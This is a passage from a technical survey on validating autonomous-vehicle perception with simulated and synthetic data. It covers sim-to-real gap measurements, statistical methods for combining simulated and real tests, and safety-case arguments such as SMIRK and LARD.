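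Another way to obtain matched scenes is to draw a virtual obstacle into a real car's camera images while it drives. *Sim-on-Wheels* (2023) tested a real obstacle and its virtual copy in the same position, with the same starting point and planned path. It compared the images, the overlap of the perception system's output and the braking, and found only small differences, although the car's trajectory changed slightly. This is good evidence that tests with inserted objects predict results with real ones, but it provides no evidence about fully rendered streets, because the road, light and weather were real in both cases.

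### Detectors on reconstructed drives

Neural reconstruction, which turns a recorded drive into a 3D model, produces matched real and synthetic scenes with little extra work. An engineer renders the model from the real camera's positions, so every rendered frame has a real counterpart.

*NeuroNCAP* (2024) compares detection on rendered and real images for 14 drives from nuScenes, a public dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore. It uses the nuScenes detection score, which combines mAP with errors in the position, size, direction and speed of the boxes. The driving system UniAD scored practically the same on rendered and real images, while the scores of another system, VAD, differed by about 3 points. A gap that affects only one system can reverse the ranking of the two if their real scores differ by less than the gap.

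Both systems also collided no more often on the rendered images than on the real ones. Fewer collisions would make the simulated test slightly lenient. The comparison covers only drives that took place, so it does not test the near-collisions the simulator is meant to create, which have no real recordings to compare with.

*Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* (2024) measures detection agreement, which is how closely a detector's output on a rendered frame matches its output on the real one. Agreement fell as the researchers included more distant objects, up to the dataset's limit of 30 to 50 metres, depending on the class. It rose when they trained the detectors further on rendered images. A team that retrains its detector this way has to install the retrained version in the car, so that the detector it validated is the one in use, and check its performance on real images.

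The test viewpoints lay between images used to build the reconstruction. Errors grow when the virtual camera leaves the recorded path, so agreement would probably be lower one lane to the side.

### Looking for simulated failures in real recordings

If a detector misses pedestrians beside parked vans in a simulator, a team can check whether it also does so on real data by finding recordings of the same situation and running the detector on them. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021) automates the search by using a scenario program in Scenic as the query. The program that generated the failures therefore also defines which real scenes match.

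A recorded scene matches if the program could have produced its labels. The software checks this in steps.

1. It assigns each object in the program to a labelled object, for instance "parked" to the third car in the label.
2. It takes the objects' properties in order of dependence. If the program places a pedestrian relative to a car, the car's position comes first.
3. For each property, a solver determines whether the program allows the recorded value, given the values already checked. If not, the software tries another assignment.
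4. Finally, it checks the program's `require` conditions.

The researchers tested the search with five traffic scenarios on 700 images from nuScenes, and asked three people to do the same search by eye. The people agreed on 49 matches. The software found all of these and 20 more, of which 12 were matches the people had missed and 8 were mistakes. The mistakes came from inaccurate labels, such as a pedestrian whose recorded position was in a junction although the image showed them on the pavement. The search took 7 to 40 minutes per scenario.

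Kim and colleagues tested only the search and did not run a perception model on the matches, so their experiment does not show how many simulated failures recur in real data. One of the five scenarios, in which a car cuts in from the right, had no match. A rare condition would usually have none, and a team would then have to record or stage the situation.

The matching rule also makes it hard to search for scenes in fog, because the software ignores any property missing from the labels. The nuScenes labels in the experiment included only position, heading and class, so a query for a pedestrian in fog would return pedestrians in any weather. The team would first have to add the weather to the labels, from weather records or by looking at the images.

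*Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (2025) extends the method from single moments to sequences. Sequences matter for failures that depend on movement, since a single frame cannot show whether a car is cutting in or holding its position.

Where no real data exactly match the synthetic scenes, researchers can compare trends. *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation* (2024) reports that no real dataset matched its synthetic scenes closely enough to check the errors it found. The study instead varied how much of a car was hidden, in images made from real photographs and in fully synthetic ones, and compared the effect on the detector. A similar test for fog could plot recall against visibility in a fog chamber and in a simulator.

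### Repeating simulated tests on a track

A test track lets a team stage a simulated scenario that never occurred in its recordings. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* describes scenarios as programs, runs them in a simulator, and repeats selected cases with a real automated car at an industrial test facility. It concludes that simulation can identify cases worth running on the track, and that such experiments can measure the gap between simulation and track.

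A team that repeats this kind of experiment should report two rates: the share of simulated failures that recur on the track, and the share of simulated passes that are also passes there. A simulated failure that does not recur uses some track time, but a simulated pass that becomes a real failure is a hazard the simulation missed. Because track time is expensive, a team will be tempted to repeat only the failures, and it would then learn nothing about missed hazards. Even if it repeats 20 simulated passes and the car passes every time, up to 14 per cent of simulated passes could still fail on the track, at 95 per cent confidence.

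The verdicts also depend on braking and steering, not only on perception. A car can fail to detect a pedestrian for half a second in reality but not in simulation and still stop in time in both, so an unchanged verdict does not mean that the detections were the same.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SSP*, added generated video to the comparison. They started from a synthetic video of a dangerous event and recorded its defining features, including the road layout, the role and movement of each road user, and who passed first. They then rebuilt the event in CARLA and staged it on a closed proving ground, using each version only after checking that it kept these features. Without this check, two videos labelled "cut-in" could differ in speed and distance, and a difference in scores could not be attributed to the synthetic images.

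They used the three versions to test vision-language-action models, which take in video and output a scene description and a path for the car. The table gives a combined score for understanding, path and response to risk, averaged over two events.

| Version of the event | Score |
|---|---|
| Generated video | 0.259 |
| CARLA | 0.291 |
| Proving ground | 0.325 |

On average, the synthetic versions were harder than the real one, which is the safer direction for an error. But in the cut-in event, the models scored highest in CARLA. The direction of the error therefore changed with the scenario, so adding a fixed amount to every simulated score would not correct it. The comparison covered only two events and three models, and the scores do not measure detection separately.

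### Whether the model relies on the same evidence

In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) tested the fourth kind of prediction, whether a model reaches its output for the same reasons on synthetic images as on real ones. They used 96 real images from KITTI, and ten image generators each made a synthetic counterpart of every image. Three fixed models then processed the images. One predicts a steering angle, another marks the area where a car can drive, and the third marks lane lines.

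To find the evidence behind an output, a program gradually changes the pixels of an image until the output has moved by a set amount, while keeping the changes as small as it can. The places where it had to change the image most are the decisive evidence. The program averages these changes over a grid of 16 by 16 squares, giving a map M. For a real image r and its synthetic counterpart s, the decisive-feature fidelity (DFF) is

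DFF = (1/256) Σ (M(r)ₚ − M(s)ₚ)²

summed over the squares p. Despite its name it measures a distance, so 0 means that the evidence was the same.

Safaei and colleagues first checked that DFF works. They retrained one copy of the steering model to get the answer from a small patch painted into a corner of the image, and another to ignore the patch and use the road. The two copies matched the original model's output equally well. The first copy's map concentrated on the patch, at 3.5 times the level expected by chance, and its DFF from the original model was about twice the second copy's. DFF can therefore detect a model that gives the right output for the wrong reason, at least for steering.

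The table shows that the rank correlation between output agreement and DFF was not strongly negative, so similar outputs did not imply similar evidence. The "other scenes" are 60 more image pairs from two drives that the generators had not been trained on.

| Model | Correlation, 96 pairs | Correlation, other scenes | Average output agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering angle | +0.22 | −0.07 | 0.32 |
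| Drivable area | −0.14 | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| Lane lines | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0.12 |

Visual realism was not a much better guide. A standard measure of how similar two images look to people had a rank correlation with DFF of at most 0.22 in either direction. One exception was the drivable-area model on the other scenes, where the correlation was −0.41 and images that matched their targets more closely tended to produce more similar evidence.

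The researchers also counted the cases that looked good and had similar outputs but differed in evidence. They found 426 among 2,880 (14.8 per cent), against the 13.5 per cent expected if the two were unrelated. The excess is statistically significant but small, so the result is best read as showing almost no relationship, not as a sign that realistic images are especially misleading.

The study's 96 pairs come from only three drives, so many show similar streets. The generators learned to imitate Virtual KITTI 2, the rendered copy of KITTI, so "realism" here means resemblance to rendered images, not photographs. Three of the ten generators produced visibly broken images, but leaving these generators out did not strengthen the relationship.

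The outputs also agreed poorly. The drivable areas in real and synthetic images overlapped by 45 per cent on average, and one lane-line example counted as high fidelity with an agreement of only 0.20. The study cannot rule out that a simulator whose outputs match closely would preserve the evidence better.

The maps are also noisy. Safaei and colleagues repeated the analysis with a different explanation method and compared how the two methods ranked cases by the difference in evidence. The rankings were similar for the drivable-area model, with a correlation of 0.87, but largely different for steering and lane lines, with correlations of 0.13 and 0.11. Both methods showed a weak relationship between outputs and evidence, but conclusions about a single image or generator are unreliable.

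Safaei and colleagues recommend using the measure only to pick out simulated tests to examine by hand when the difference in evidence is large. A small difference does not show that a test is valid.

### From clear weather to fog

None of the figures above is for fog alone, and most come from indoor rooms or daytime roads. The measures of realism are also biased toward ordinary conditions. Yao and colleagues built their style distance from virtual scenes in ordinary daylight, in the morning and under cloud, and note that an earlier texture-based measure covered only urban scenes in clear weather.

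A simulator must be valid in clear weather for its fog tests to be valid, but that is not enough. If a detector performs similarly on real and rendered streets by day, the simulator's models of the road, the cars and the camera are probably adequate for that detector. This comparison does not test how well the simulator reproduces the fog's density, the glow around lamps, or the noise that remains in a real image when the contrast is almost gone, because errors in these appear only in fog. Agreement between real and synthetic results on reconstructed drives also fell with distance, and fog makes even near objects faint, so it is reasonable to expect lower agreement in fog.

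Mohamed and Huang's Clear2Fog experiment comes closest to directly testing whether detectors rank in the same order in synthetic and real fog. The order of its three detectors was reversed in real fog, so choosing the best one on the synthetic test would have meant choosing the worst one for real fog.

The result is weaker evidence against synthetic tests than it appears, because the margins in real fog were small and the detectors differed mainly in how much of the computed fog they had trained on. From Elmquist and colleagues' findings, one would expect the test to be misleading in that situation. The experiment is a good reason not to test a detector on the kind of fog it has trained on, but it doesn't show much about detectors trained only on real data. Metzen and colleagues' generated images of the orange minivan in snow also failed to predict one classifier's errors on real images.

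Xia and colleagues argue that a team using simulated rain has to establish whether it can measure the gap to real rain and whether that gap changes the conclusion of the test. They mention the S2R-Bench benchmark, which compares perception under normal conditions, real sensor disturbances and simulated ones. This is the right kind of comparison because it can show whether a simulated disturbance reduces perception performance as much as a real one does.

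A real test in clear weather is also a cheap alternative to a synthetic fog test. In lidar experiments by Hahner and colleagues, five detectors trained on clear scans ranked almost the same in clear weather and in real dense fog, with only one of the ten pairs reversed. A team choosing between these detectors would have done well without any fog data. However, the average score fell by between 31 and 39 points in fog, and the team could not have predicted this drop from the clear-weather scores.

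A team could run a fair test on Seeing Through Fog, which has clear and foggy recordings from the same sensors. The team would add computed fog to the clear recordings, then compare the scores of a dozen detectors, trained only on real data, in computed and real fog. The two sets would be matched for visibility, time of day and object distance as far as the data allow. To be useful for ranking detectors, computed fog would have to put more pairs of detectors in the same order as real fog does than the clear recordings do. To predict the average score in real fog, the drop from clear weather to computed fog would have to match the drop from clear weather to real fog.

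## Combining many simulated tests with few real ones

A team with some real tests can still use a simulator whose scores are wrong. The team can measure the simulator's error on scenes tested both in simulation and in reality, then use that error to correct a much larger number of simulated results.

### What real tests alone can show

Suppose a detector finds every pedestrian in n independent real tests. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

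p ≈ ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule of three to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. If an event has not occurred in n cases, and n is above 30, the 95 per cent upper bound on its rate is about 3/n. After a detector has been tested on 100 pedestrians without a miss, its true miss rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. Lowering the bound to 0.1 per cent takes 3,000 different pedestrians without a miss. A single miss raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

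Dividing the tests among cells makes the bounds much weaker. If ten equally common cells each have 100 tests without a miss, the upper bound on the miss rate is 3 per cent in every cell, and the average of the ten bounds is also 3 per cent. Pooling the same 1,000 tests gives a bound of 0.3 per cent, provided they sample the cells in the same proportions as traffic. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining such bounds compounds their pessimism. However, the pooled bound can be too optimistic for a single cell, because one cell could have a miss rate of 3 per cent while the other nine have none.

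### Real tests with simulated twins

To get more out of n real tests, a team can rebuild each scene in a simulator and run the detector on this twin as well. Let F be 1 if the detector finds the pedestrian in the real test and 0 if it does not, and let G be the same for the twin. The team also runs N further simulated tests, with results G′, on scenes drawn from the same distribution. With bars for averages, the estimate of real recall is

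F̄ − β (Ḡ − Ḡ′)

where β is a number the team chooses. Statisticians call G a control variate. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, apply the method to vehicles and robots.

Suppose the detector finds 80 of 100 pedestrians in the real tests and 82 in the twins, and its recall is 0.78 over 10,000 further simulated tests. The 100 scenes were evidently a little easier than average, since the detector's simulated recall was higher on them than on the rest. With β = 0.9, the estimate drops from 0.80 to 0.80 − 0.9 × (0.82 − 0.78) = 0.764.

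The saving depends on the correlation r between F and G. If σ_F and σ_G are their standard deviations, the variance of the estimate is

(σ_F² − 2βrσ_Fσ_G + β²σ_G²)/n + β²σ_G²/N

Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives β = r (σ_F/σ_G) × N/(n + N). Putting this back into the formula leaves

(σ_F²/n) × (1 − r² N/(n + N))

The factor σ_F²/n is the variance from the real tests alone, so dividing n by the bracket gives the number of real tests that would achieve the same variance as the combination. The table lists this number for n = 100.

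| Correlation r | 1,000 simulated tests | 10,000 simulated tests | Unlimited simulated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 129 | 133 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 180 | 194 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 379 | 505 | 526 |
| 0.99 | 917 | 3,378 | 5,025 |

At r = 0.5, ten thousand simulated tests are worth 33 real ones, and running more simulated tests adds almost nothing. A team would then do better to spend its money on a better simulator or more real tests.

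The estimate stays essentially unbiased even if the simulator is wrong, as long as the n real scenes and the N simulated ones are random samples from the same distribution. If simulated recall is 0.2 too high everywhere, both Ḡ and Ḡ′ are 0.2 too high and the error cancels. A poor simulator lowers r, which reduces the saving without biasing the estimate. Luo and colleagues note that calculating β from the same pairs as the estimate introduces a very small bias. Using separate pairs for β removes it.

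### Prediction-powered inference

In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) combined a small set of measurements with a machine-learning model's predictions for many more cases. They estimated an average by adding the mean prediction to the mean error of the predictions on the measured cases, which is the formula above with β = 1. The resulting confidence intervals are valid without any assumption about the model, and they get narrower as its predictions improve.

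When β, the weight on the predictions, is fixed at 1, poor predictions can make the estimate worse than one from the real tests alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026) describes the later version, in which β is adjustable. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed β, and a suitable β keeps its variance no higher than that of an estimate from the real tests alone.

The predictions can also come from a model run on real images. A team with a hundred labelled foggy frames and thousands of unlabelled ones could have a large vision model label the rest, then use the hundred to correct for the model's mistakes.

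### Savings in driving and robotics

Luo and colleagues tested the method on real drives replayed in a neural reconstruction simulator, estimating the average distance to the nearest vehicle and the average deviation from the lane centre. They also tested it on a four-legged robot, measuring how well the robot kept to a commanded speed.

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) used prediction-powered inference to evaluate a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them down. They call their method SureSim and score each trial from 0 to 1.

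| Task | Real tests with twins | Further simulated tests | Correlation | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving at intersections, nearest vehicle | 138 | 781 | above 0.9 | equivalent to 807 real tests |
| Four-legged robot | 200 | 400 | 0.07 | none |
| Robot arm, policy trained on one object | 60 | 700 | about 0.7 | over 25% of real trials |
| Robot arm, general policy | 60 | 2,100 | 0.59 | over 20% of real trials |
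| Robot arm, general policy, easier positions | 60 | 2,100 | −0.05 | none |

The driving result is by far the best, but the replay starts from the recorded traffic, which largely determines how close the nearest vehicle comes. A detector's simulated misses in fog would probably match its real ones less well.

For the four-legged robot, Luo and colleagues used 50 of the 200 pairs to train a network that predicts the real result from the simulated one. This raised the correlation to 0.62 but left only 150 pairs for the estimate, and the variance fell by just 6 per cent. They report a gain equivalent to 38 per cent more real tests, but this figure appears to leave out the 50 pairs used for training.

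For the robot arm, a correlation of 0.7 should narrow the confidence interval by about a quarter according to the formula, but it narrowed by only 14 per cent, from 0.187 to 0.160. Much of the difference is probably because an interval that is valid for any number of tests has to be wider, and the formula only describes the variance.

That tradeoff seems worthwhile. Badithela and colleagues tested how often each type of interval contained the true value, using artificial data with a known average and experiments in which one simulator setting stood in for reality. SureSim's intervals reached the intended rate in every test. Control-variate intervals, built as *Sim2Val* describes with an estimated variance, fell short in some settings as the number of simulated tests grew. This happened mainly where the intervals were narrowest, and a team working with real data could not detect it without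 knowing the true value.

*X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) does not need twins. Its method trains a network on results from related tests, uses it to predict the results of new ones, and corrects it with real results from the target domain. To estimate a driving policy's error in Germany, the researchers trained the network on American results and then adapted it to German ones. This lowered the variance of the estimate by 15 to 20 per cent, so 100 German tests gave about the same precision as 118 to 125 would have without the method. Using the results of five earlier versions of a policy lowered the variance for the newest one by 38.4 per cent, but that experiment used closed-loop simulation in place of real driving.

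These studies all estimate how a vehicle or robot drives, walks or handles objects, and none measures a detector's recall. The same mathematics applies to recall, but the correlation between simulated and real results in fog would have to be measured in a new experiment.

### Rare failures

The method works worst for systems that seldom fail. In the last row of the table, the robot's average real score was 0.983. The real scores varied so little that their variance was half that of the differences between real and simulated scores, so simulation could only add noise.

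If a detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000, about nine in ten sets of 100 real tests will contain no misses. Every F in such a set is 1, so the correlation is undefined and the estimated variance is zero. A program that doesn't check for this would report 100 per cent recall with no uncertainty, although the tests support only the 3/n bound. It takes about 10,000 real tests to see ten misses, and even ten are very few for estimating r.

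The correlation can also be low when the simulator is very useful for finding failures. Suppose the simulated detector misses every pedestrian that the real one misses, plus nine others for each of those. If the real detector misses 0.1 per cent of pedestrians and the simulated one misses 1 per cent, r is only 0.31, and adding simulated tests to 100 real ones gives at most the precision of 111 real tests alone.

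A team can get more information from each test by recording a quantity that varies from test to test, such as the distance at which the detector first finds the pedestrian. This makes r easier to estimate, but the result is an average distance, not a miss rate. *Sim2Val* and *X4Val* estimate only averages and leave measures of rare, severe outcomes to future work.

### Choosing scenes

Teams naturally want to spend their real tests on scenes that went badly in simulation. They can do so if they fix the selection probabilities in advance and correct for them. Suppose the detector fails in 500 of 10,000 simulated scenes. The team stages 50 of these for real, chosen at random, and 50 of the other 9,500. The real detector misses the pedestrian in 30 of the first 50 and in 1 of the second. A plain average gives a miss rate of 31 per cent, but weighting each group by its share of the scenes gives

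0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.049

or about 5 per cent.

This correction is impossible if the team adds or drops scenes after seeing the real results, because nobody then knows each scene's probability of being included in the sample. Leaving out pairs because the simulator got them wrong is especially harmful, since the correction comes from those pairs. Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, prove a related result for weighted averages of real tests. Weights that depend on the outcomes bias the average, and weighting then beats a plain average only when the reduction in variance exceeds the square of that bias.

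Badithela and colleagues choose their real trials at random and suggest active selection as future work. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) tests active selection on a real robot with a budget of 100 trials, comparing six combinations of a predictive model and a rule for choosing trials. The trials vary in camera viewpoint, table height and object position.

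Tuning the simulator on the pairs breaks the guarantee in the same way, because the errors measured on those pairs are then too small. *X4Val* avoids this by splitting the real tests into several groups and using each group to correct a predictor trained on the others, so all the real tests still contribute to the estimate.

### The empty cell

None of this helps with a cell that has no real tests. With n = 0, there are no pairs from which to measure the simulator's error, and the variance formula divides by zero. Pairs from other cells cannot substitute, because the proof assumes that the pairs come from the distribution whose average the team wants. Luo and colleagues state this limit for *X4Val*, where American data improved the predictor but the correction came from German results.

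To estimate real recall in the empty cell, fog at night, a team has to add an assumption, which could be based on the neighbouring cells. Suppose real recall is below simulated recall by 0.01 on clear days, 0.03 on clear nights and 0.06 in fog by day. Darkness then adds 0.02 to the difference and fog adds 0.05. If these effects add up, the difference in fog at night is 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.08, and a simulated recall of 0.85 gives an estimated real recall of 0.77.

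The assumption is that fog and darkness do not interact in their effect on the simulator's error. This is doubtful here, because headlamps light up the fog only when both are present, so errors in simulating the glow would not appear in the three neighbouring cells. The team can at least test the assumption where it has data, for example by predicting the difference for rain at night from its neighbours and comparing the result with real recordings.

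Alternatively, the team can assume a limit on the gap between simulated and real rates and take the worst case. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example in which traffic near-misses occur in 17 of 500 real scenarios (3.4 per cent) and 45 of 2,000 simulated ones (2.25 per cent). The simulator passes if there is 95 per cent confidence that the two estimates differ by less than 2 percentage points. It reaches only 83 per cent at first, but passes after an improvement. A further 50,000 simulated scenarios then put the simulated rate between 2.7 and 3.0 per cent.

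That interval applies to the simulated rate. With the tolerance of 2 points added, the real rate could be about 5 per cent, and more simulation cannot reduce the tolerance. Zhao and colleagues warn that small samples usually contain no rare failures, so a real and a simulated set can agree while both miss the problem. In an empty cell, the team has to take the tolerance from other cells, which assumes that the simulator is no less accurate in the empty cell than in those.

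The third possibility is to run a few tests in a fog chamber or on a track and pair them with simulated copies. This gives real measurements of the right combination of conditions, but it assumes that the gap between simulation and reality is the same at the test site as on the road, despite the short distances, the dummy and the artificial fog. Thirty tests without a miss would bound the miss rate at 10 per cent, and only for scenes like those tested. If all thirty use the same dummy in the same place, they are hardly independent.

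Even a few real recordings from the cell itself make these assumptions unnecessary. With 30 randomly sampled pedestrians in night fog, 10,000 simulated tests and a correlation of 0.9 between real and simulated results, the combined estimate is about as precise as one from 156 real tests. But 30 pairs give only a rough estimate of the correlation, so the true equivalent could be anywhere from about 80 to about 310 real tests.

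## Whether synthetic coverage can support a safety claim

A developer may want to claim that a detector is good enough across its whole ODD, including cells with no recordings. This claim needs an argument as well as evidence, and the argument from synthetic coverage has five premises.

1. The ODD's parameters capture every condition that affects the detector.
2. The team has tested every cell that can occur.
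3. Each synthetic sample shows the cell it is meant to show and has correct labels.
4. In every cell, the error rate on real data exceeds the error rate on synthetic data by no more than a known margin.
5. Weighted by frequency and harm, the synthetic error rates plus their margins meet the safety requirement.

If all five are true, the detector is adequate across the ODD. Let sᵢ be the miss rate on synthetic data in cell i, mᵢ the margin, wᵢ the cell's share of operation, hᵢ the harm a miss does there, and R the limit that the requirement sets. The last premise is then

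Σ wᵢ hᵢ (sᵢ + mᵢ) ≤ R

The logic is sound, so any disagreement has to be about the premises.

### Is the list of conditions complete?

Synthetic tests include only the conditions developers have listed, so they cannot reveal the ones developers overlooked. The detector may reasonably be excused from handling unlisted conditions if the vehicle can identify unfamiliar input and stop. The safety claim then depends on the component that identifies unfamiliar input, which needs its own evidence.

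Real driving can show how incomplete the list is. Suppose a team traces N real failures to their causes, and N₁ of these causes occurred exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure has a new cause is about N₁/N. With 200 failures and 12 causes seen once, that is 6 per cent. The estimate assumes that the team notices its failures and that future driving resembles past driving.

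### Do the tests reach every cell?

A full operational design domain (ODD) has too many combinations of conditions to test, and some simulators cannot produce all of them. CARLA, for example, cannot produce snow. Developers can reduce the number of combinations or test only pairs or triples of values, but EASA has not said how much coverage is enough. One classifier mistook an orange minivan for a snowplough only when three features occurred together, so testing pairs would not reliably have exposed the error.

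This premise is the easiest to check. After the planned tests, a team can draw 300 untested cells at random and run the detector on each. If it passes in all of them, then by the 3/n bound at most 1 per cent of the untested cells would fail, at 95 per cent confidence. This result applies only to synthetic data and to cells that the simulator can render.

### Are the samples what they should be?

Synthetic data can contain errors, such as the earlier examples of lidar data unaffected by the fog setting and a generated moose that probably had no label. Most such errors are faults in tools, so a team can find and repair them. To find them, the team can measure contrast at known distances, compare renderings with recordings from a fog chamber, and have annotators check a random sample of frames.

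Disagreements about what counts as a correct label are harder to settle. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022), a safety case for a simulated pedestrian braking system, includes an image of a pedestrian at the edge of the frame with little more than an arm visible. The simulator's bounding box is far larger than the arm, probably because a single pixel of the person appears lower down. The detector's smaller box therefore counts as a false detection, although braking would have been right. A team can measure how much such disagreements matter by having people annotate a sample of synthetic frames under the rules used for real frames, then scoring the detector against both sets of labels.

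### Is the margin known?

This is the weakest premise, because the cells that need synthetic tests lack the real data needed to measure a margin. A team can use a margin from neighbouring cells, but margins have differed between detectors and even changed sign between scenarios.

Matching scores in a neighbouring cell are also weak support if the detector used different evidence to reach them. Safaei and colleagues found almost no relationship between matching outputs and matching evidence, and they call their method a diagnostic rather than a safety certificate. One version of the method uses a segmentation network to sort the evidence by type of object. An engineer can then see whether a steering model relies more on the sky and less on lane edges in synthetic images, which would be a reason not to transfer the margin.

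A team can test the transfer on cells that have real data by predicting each cell's margin from its neighbours. But these cells cover more common conditions, so the transfer may be less accurate for cells with no real data.

### Does the sum meet the requirement?

The margin can be large. Suppose the weighted miss rate must not exceed 1 per cent, ordinary cells contribute 0.8 per cent including margin, and dense fog at night makes up one frame in 4,000, as assumed earlier.

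If a miss in night fog does no more harm than any other miss, a detector that misses every pedestrian there adds only 0.025 points and the system still passes, so the synthetic fog tests cannot affect the verdict. If a miss there counts 40 times as much, the same detector adds a full point and the system fails. With that weighting, the system passes only if the detector misses no more than 20 per cent of pedestrians in night fog. If the synthetic miss rate is 5 per cent, the real rate can be up to 15 points higher. A gap within that limit is much easier to show than close agreement between the two rates.

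However, the verdict depends on the harm weight, which is a judgement. At a weight of 100, the limit falls to 8 per cent and the margin to 3 points. A team should therefore fix the weights before it sees the results and report how the verdict changes under other weights. Accident statistics and weather records can narrow the range of plausible weights.

### Claims that need fewer premises

Developers can use synthetic tests to support more modest claims.

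| Claim | What it needs | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic tests find faults | plausible samples, and a real check of each fault | few of the faults recur on real data |
| Synthetic tests show which data to collect next | a rough ranking of cells by difficulty | cells ranked as hard turn out to be easy in recordings |
| Performance does not collapse in any cell | samples for every cell, and a simulator in which any real collapse would also appear | a real collapse in a cell that passed |

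The claim about finding faults is the best supported. Each fault is confirmed or rejected separately, so the claim needs no margin and no complete list. The search with generated minivans uncovered a weakness that real photographs confirmed.

Using synthetic tests to guide data collection is nearly as safe, because a wrong ranking mostly leads to some wasted recording trips. The exception is a cell that the tests wrongly rank as easy, since nobody goes out to record it and the error can go uncorrected.

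A claim that performance does not collapse covers every cell, so it needs almost the whole argument, only with a coarser margin. Tests on the generated minivans did not reveal such a collapse in one of the classifiers. This matters because a car caught by fog outside its ODD mainly needs its perception not to collapse before it has stopped.

### SMIRK, a complete safety case in a simulator

Borg and colleagues built a safety case for SMIRK to find out what a complete one involves. SMIRK is an emergency braking system that runs in the commercial simulator ESI Pro-SiVIC. When the radar detects an object less than four seconds from collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. An anomaly detector, called a safety cage, rejects objects that look unlike the training data. The car brakes if the network detects a pedestrian and the safety cage does not reject the object.

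The safety case covers a very small ODD. The car drives at up to 70 kilometres an hour on single-lane rural asphalt in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line at constant speed. The safety case follows AMLAS, a University of York process that requires 34 pieces of evidence, from a system description to an error log.

The data requirements cover relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy. For example, the images must show pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 metres, and no bounding box may be more than 10 per cent larger than necessary. Borg and colleagues took the pedestrian types from the simulator's catalogue of eight human models and ran 616 scenarios with each. They used three of the models for training and two for testing during development, and kept a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker for the final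 check by a separate team. The table gives the results of that check.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

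Borg and colleagues conclude that the system meets every requirement. The detector alone had too many false detections, and the cage removed most of them. But the limit for sequences is 1 per cent where they first state the requirement and 3 per cent where they judge the results. One figure is presumably a mistake, and the complete system fails under the 1 per cent limit.

The cage also raised the number of missed pedestrians within 80 metres from 210 to 2,972. The construction worker accounts for 92 per cent of the increase, probably because his clothes look unlike anything in the training data. All the added misses were within 50 metres. If the worker appears in about a third of the frames at that range, as the even split between the models suggests, the system missed him in 8 to 9 per cent of them. That is above the 7 per cent limit, which the system meets only because the other two pedestrians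 bring down the average. Borg and colleagues examined children separately, as the most troublesome group, but not the worker.

They then tested the whole system in 25 pedestrian scenarios, chosen from 2,430 possible combinations to cover every pair of values. The system braked at the first opportunity in all 25, including the four with the construction worker, and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit them at almost full speed.

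SMIRK drives only in the simulator that produced its test images, so its synthetic and operating data are of the same kind, and the premise about the margin is true by construction. Most of the premise about conditions is too, because the simulator contains only what somebody put there. Even in this ideal case, the average masked a failure to meet the limit for one type of person.

Borg and colleagues state that SMIRK must never run in a real vehicle, and that they have not systematically analysed how the safety case would carry over to one. They expect the requirements to carry over but the data and deployment parts to change most. They name two weaknesses: every pedestrian has the same radar signature, and the images contain almost nothing that could be mistaken for a pedestrian except the geometric shapes they added. A real roadside has signposts, bushes and bins, so the low rate of false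 detections is the result least likely to hold outside the simulator. The group had earlier found that nearly identical scenarios can give considerably different results in two simulators.

### Runway detection, with some real landings

Aircraft makers have a similar shortage of data, because flying test approaches is expensive and can be dangerous in bad conditions. *LARD* (2023) introduced an open dataset of runway images from Google Earth and 103 hand-labelled frames from videos of real landings. Those frames allow a small check against the real world, which SMIRK's data does not.

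*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) extends the synthetic part to three virtual globes and two flight simulators. It defines the ODD as a cone of approach positions between 6,000 and 280 metres from the runway threshold, up to 3 degrees to either side, in good weather. For each of about 980 runways, it samples 30 positions in every image source.

About a quarter of the resulting images failed quality control. Some camera positions were inside a hillside in the source's terrain model, and some runways had smeared or missing markings. Bougacha and colleagues had already dropped 40 of the 300 busiest airports because of poor satellite images. These exclusions are sensible for a dataset, but a safety argument would have to cover the excluded cases, since an aircraft may still land at an airport that is poorly rendered in a virtual globe.

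The position of the same runway corner also differs by up to several metres between the five sources. The researchers therefore measured the corners separately in each source, because the labels would otherwise have been useless. A team that combines simulators for road scenes is likely to find similar offsets.

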